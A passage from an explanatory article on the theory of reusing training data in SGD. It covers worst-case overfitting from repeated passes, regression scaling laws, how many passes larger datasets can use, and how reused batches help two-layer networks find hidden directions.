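up to a constant ceiling. The first part is what the model has yet to learn, and the second comes from overfitting. With η = 1/√n and two passes, the second part is √2, so the excess loss can be a constant that does not shrink however large the dataset is. After one pass with the same step size, it was of order 1/√n.

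Smaller steps reduce the damage. The two parts are equal when the step size η is T^(−3/4), which gives an excess of order T^(−1/4). Reducing the excess to 1/√n takes T = n² steps, or n passes over the data. The table gives the figures for 10,000 examples, leaving out constants.

| Passes | Best step size | Order of excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.032 |
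| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.010 |

In this worst case, a developer who goes past the first pass needs 10,000 passes to get back to where the first one ended.

### How the bad example works

In the construction, each training example is a random half of a very long list of directions. The loss on an example is flat while w is small and rises if w moves far along any direction in that example's half. If the list has more than 2^n directions, there is a good chance that some direction u is in none of the n examples. With three examples and eight directions, for instance, the chance is about 66%. Moving w far along u doesn't raise the training loss, but it raises the population loss, because half of all fresh examples contain u.

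A second, smaller part of the loss steers the weights towards u. During the first pass, the weights stay close to zero, but tiny changes in them record which examples the run has used. When the pass ends, this record determines a direction that is missing from every training example, and the slopes at the kinks make later steps follow it. This can't happen during the first pass, because u also has to be missing from examples that the run hasn't reached yet.

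The result holds for any order of the examples, reshuffled or not. It also holds for sampling with replacement after about n log n steps, when the run has probably used every example.

The construction needs about 512 weights per example, which is not far-fetched, since a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has over 200 per picture. But real networks don't meet the other assumptions. Their losses aren't convex, and although those losses may have kinks, ordinary photographs and text don't come from a source designed to store a record of the training set at the kinks and use it to harm generalisation. In measurements on language models, a second pass helps nearly as much as fresh text, which suggests that such failures are rare in practice. Still, the theorem shows that convexity and a well-chosen step size aren't enough to make a second pass safe.

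Vansover-Hager and colleagues also proved that a single pass with the standard step size can end with a training loss far above its minimum, even though the population loss is close to the best possible. A small generalisation gap therefore can't explain why one pass works.

### Linear regression that needs many passes

Linear regression has a smooth loss, and here theorists can calculate how much a repeated pass is worth. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, by Lin, Wu and Bartlett, assumes random inputs that vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others. Two exponents, both greater than 1, describe the problem:

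- The inputs' variance along the i-th direction is i^(−a), so a larger a means that the inputs vary in fewer directions.
- The i-th direction contributes i^(−b) to the variance of the correct answer, so a larger b means that fewer directions matter to the answer.

If a = 2 and b = 1.5, the tenth direction has 1/100 of the first direction's variance but about 1/32 of its effect on the answer. SGD learns each direction at a speed proportional to the inputs' variance along it, so it learns directions like the tenth slowly even though they still matter.

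After T steps, SGD has learned about T^(1/a) directions. Two errors remain, apart from noise that no model can predict:

$$\underbrace{T^{-(b-1)/a}}_{\text{directions not yet learned}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{T^{1/a}}{n}}_{\text{noise fitted along learned directions}}$$

The first error depends only on the number of steps, whether the examples are new or reused. The second depends on the number of different examples. As long as the first is larger, k passes over n examples give the same error as one pass over kn fresh examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The two errors become equal after T = n^(a/b) steps, or n^(a/b − 1) passes.

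With a = 2, b = 1.5 and a million examples, the limit is 100 passes. The table leaves out constants and assumes a model with well over 10,000 parameters, because a smaller model would have a larger error from its size alone.

| Passes | Directions learned | Error from unlearned directions | Error from fitted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
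| 1,000 | 32,000 | 0.006 | 0.032 |

One pass leaves an error of about 0.032, almost all of it from directions that SGD hasn't had time to learn. A hundred passes reduce the error to the order of 0.010, and a single pass would need about 100 million examples to match that. By 1,000 passes the model is overfitting. In Lin and colleagues' simulations with these exponents, the error fell with the number of examples at close to the predicted rates for both one-pass and multi-pass training.

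Repetition doesn't improve the rate when b is larger than a but less than a + 1. If b is 2.5 and a is still 2, fitting more than about 250 directions adds more error from noise than it removes, and one pass can learn 1,000 directions. A single pass with a smaller step size then reaches the best rate.

The analysis covers squared error and one example per step, drawn with replacement.

### Why larger datasets allow more passes

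*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, by Yan, Wen and colleagues, measures reuse by the effective reuse rate E. This is how many times larger the dataset would have to be for a single pass to match k passes, when each uses its best constant step size. If v is the value of a repeated token, E is 1 + (k − 1)v, so a second pass with v = 0.85 gives E = 1.85.

In one of their settings, linear regression with a fixed number of inputs, the inputs vary by at least some minimum amount in every direction. While k is much smaller than ln n, the error is proportional to ln(kn)/(kn), and E is close to k. When k is much larger than ln n, the error stops at a floor proportional to 1/n, which comes from having only n noisy examples. E then levels off at

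$$E \approx \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{\text{average variance of the inputs}}{\text{smallest variance of the inputs}}\cdot \ln n$$

If the average variance is four times the smallest, the limit is about 14 for a million examples and 21 for a billion. The limit grows because one pass ends above the floor by a factor proportional to ln n, so later passes can gain more on a larger dataset.

The factor of ln n depends on the constant step size. If the step size shrinks in the right way during training, a single pass comes within a constant factor of the floor, and the limit on E no longer has to grow with n. Most real training runs shrink the step size, so this proof alone is weak evidence about them.

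Yan and colleagues also analysed a setting closer to text, in which each example contains one feature and some features are far more common than others. The answers contain no noise, so the floor comes from rare features that never appear in the dataset. A larger dataset contains rarer features, which SGD needs more passes to learn, so in this setting the limit on E grows as a power of n. In their simulation the predicted power was 2/7 and the fitted one 0.279, so a thousandfold increase in data would raise the limit about sevenfold.

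They tested the idea on a language model with 300 million parameters, trained at a constant learning rate for 100 epochs on between 0.2 and 2 billion tokens. They recorded the epoch at which E fell to three-quarters of the number of passes. This epoch came later with more text, following 0.80 log n + 5.21, where n is in billions of tokens. If the logarithm is natural, this gives about 3.9 epochs for 0.2 billion tokens and 5.8 for two billion. This increase contradicts a constant R* in the effective-data law, which makes the value of repeats independent of dataset size. But the effect is small, since ten times as much text delayed that point by less than two epochs.

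### A second step that reveals a hidden direction

In the regression problems, reused examples at best match new ones. Neural networks can gain more from reuse because they also have to learn which features of the input matter. Theorists study this with inputs x made of d independent random numbers and a label y that depends only on z, the position of x along one hidden direction θ. The network has to find θ in d-dimensional space.

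Suppose the label is y = z³ − 3z, where z follows the standard bell curve. The average of y times z is E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0, so the label has no correlation with the input in any direction. An early gradient step on fresh examples relies mostly on this correlation, so it gives a neuron almost no information about θ. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) describes how many steps single-use SGD is known to need in terms of the information exponent p. This is the degree of the lowest-degree non-constant Hermite polynomial that correlates with the label, which is 3 here. When p is above 2, single-use SGD with one example per step needs about d^(p−1) steps to find θ, or d² for this label.

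Using an example twice changes this. Consider a neuron that starts with zero weights and computes σ(w·x) for some function σ. If c stands for ησ′(0)‖x‖², two steps on the same example (x, y) add

$$\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,y\,x \;+\; \eta\,y\,\sigma'(c\,y)\,x$$

to its weights, when the gradient includes only the part that depends on the label. After the first step, the neuron's response to x is proportional to y. The second step therefore uses a transformed label, y σ′(cy), instead of y. If σ′ has a quadratic part, the transformed label contains y³, and the average of y³ times z is 324, so the second step moves the weights towards θ.

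A fresh example in the second step would not have this effect. The neuron's response to it depends on the overlap between two unrelated inputs, which is about √d, compared with about d for an input with itself. With 5,000 dimensions, that is roughly 70 versus 5,000. The response is also unrelated to the new example's label.

After the first step, the weights still show no sign of θ, but the neuron's responses to its training examples already depend on their labels. Dandi and colleagues call this hidden progress. In their simulation, with 5,000 dimensions and a batch of 15,000 examples, two steps on the same batch recovered part of θ. Training with a new batch for each step recovered none of it, despite using more data.

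Reuse does not help as quickly when the label is symmetric. If flipping the input along θ leaves the label unchanged, it also leaves every transformation of the label unchanged, so none of them can correlate with z. Dandi and colleagues proved that, for such labels, no fixed number of steps on a batch of size proportional to d finds θ.

### How much reuse saves

Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, also covered symmetric labels by allowing more steps. Their method takes a trial step on one example, recomputes the gradient on that example at the new weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Two established training methods, extragradient and sharpness-aware minimisation, work similarly. For any label that is a polynomial of z, the method needs at most about d(log d)² examples to start finding θ.

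Ignoring constants, ordinary single-use SGD would need around 10¹² examples to learn a label with information exponent p = 5 in d = 1,000 dimensions. Single-use SGD on a smoothed loss needs about d^(p/2), or 30 million, and SGD that reuses examples needs about 50,000.

Some labels, such as parity labels, stay hard to learn even when training examples are reused. A parity label is +1 if an even number of certain hidden coordinates are negative and −1 if an odd number are. Because the label takes only two values, transforming it can only shift or rescale it, which adds no information.

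A network that has found part of θ may still predict poorly. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that a two-layer network trained with reused batches also reaches low error on new examples. For polynomial labels, a number of examples proportional to d, apart from logarithmic factors, is enough, and no method can succeed with fewer than about d. In their experiment with a cubic label, a network with 1,024 neurons reached low test error after many steps on a single batch of this size. SGD that used each example only once did not even begin to find θ with on the order of d² examples.

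These proofs concern random inputs with independent coordinates, and Lee, Oko and colleagues train the two layers separately. Dandi and colleagues point out that real datasets contain many similar examples, so even a single pass partly repeats its data. Deliberate reuse may therefore help less on photographs or text. The same advantage may also contribute to Charton and Kempe's results on arithmetic, where the network has to find a pattern that gives it little early signal, but the theorems don't cover their transformers or tasks.

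Theory for longer training is recent. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, derived exact equations for SGD over many passes when the label depends on a few hidden directions and the number of examples grows in proportion to the input dimension d. They found that SGD may settle on different solutions than its smooth approximations predict, with different statistical properties.

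### Which assumptions decide between harm and benefit

The worst result is for losses with kinks, where the excess loss can stay at a constant level however large the dataset is. For a smooth convex loss, Hardt and colleagues' bound limits the gap between training and population loss to 0.04 after two passes over 10,000 examples at the one-pass step size. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open exactly how much harm repeated passes can do in the smooth case.

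If the loss is smooth, the value of another pass depends on what the first one left unlearned and on how noisy the labels are. The regression with a = 2 and b = 1.5 gains from 100 passes because there is still signal to learn in the slow directions. Raising the variance of the label noise from 1 to 10 in the same formula cuts the limit on useful passes from 100 to about five, because fitted noise outweighs the remaining signal much sooner. Noise also makes duplicated rows harmful in ordinary regression.

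The two kinds of theory favour opposite step sizes. Stability bounds are tighter for small steps, because no single example can then move the weights far. Hidden progress in two-layer networks needs steps large enough that one example substantially changes a neuron's response to that example. Small steps therefore protect a model that can learn the right features in one pass, but they may remove the benefit of reuse for a model that can't.

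Of the three kinds of result, the regression theory best matches the measurements on language models, where repeats also lose their value gradually. Its formulas leave out constants, though, so a developer can't use them to calculate how many epochs to train for.
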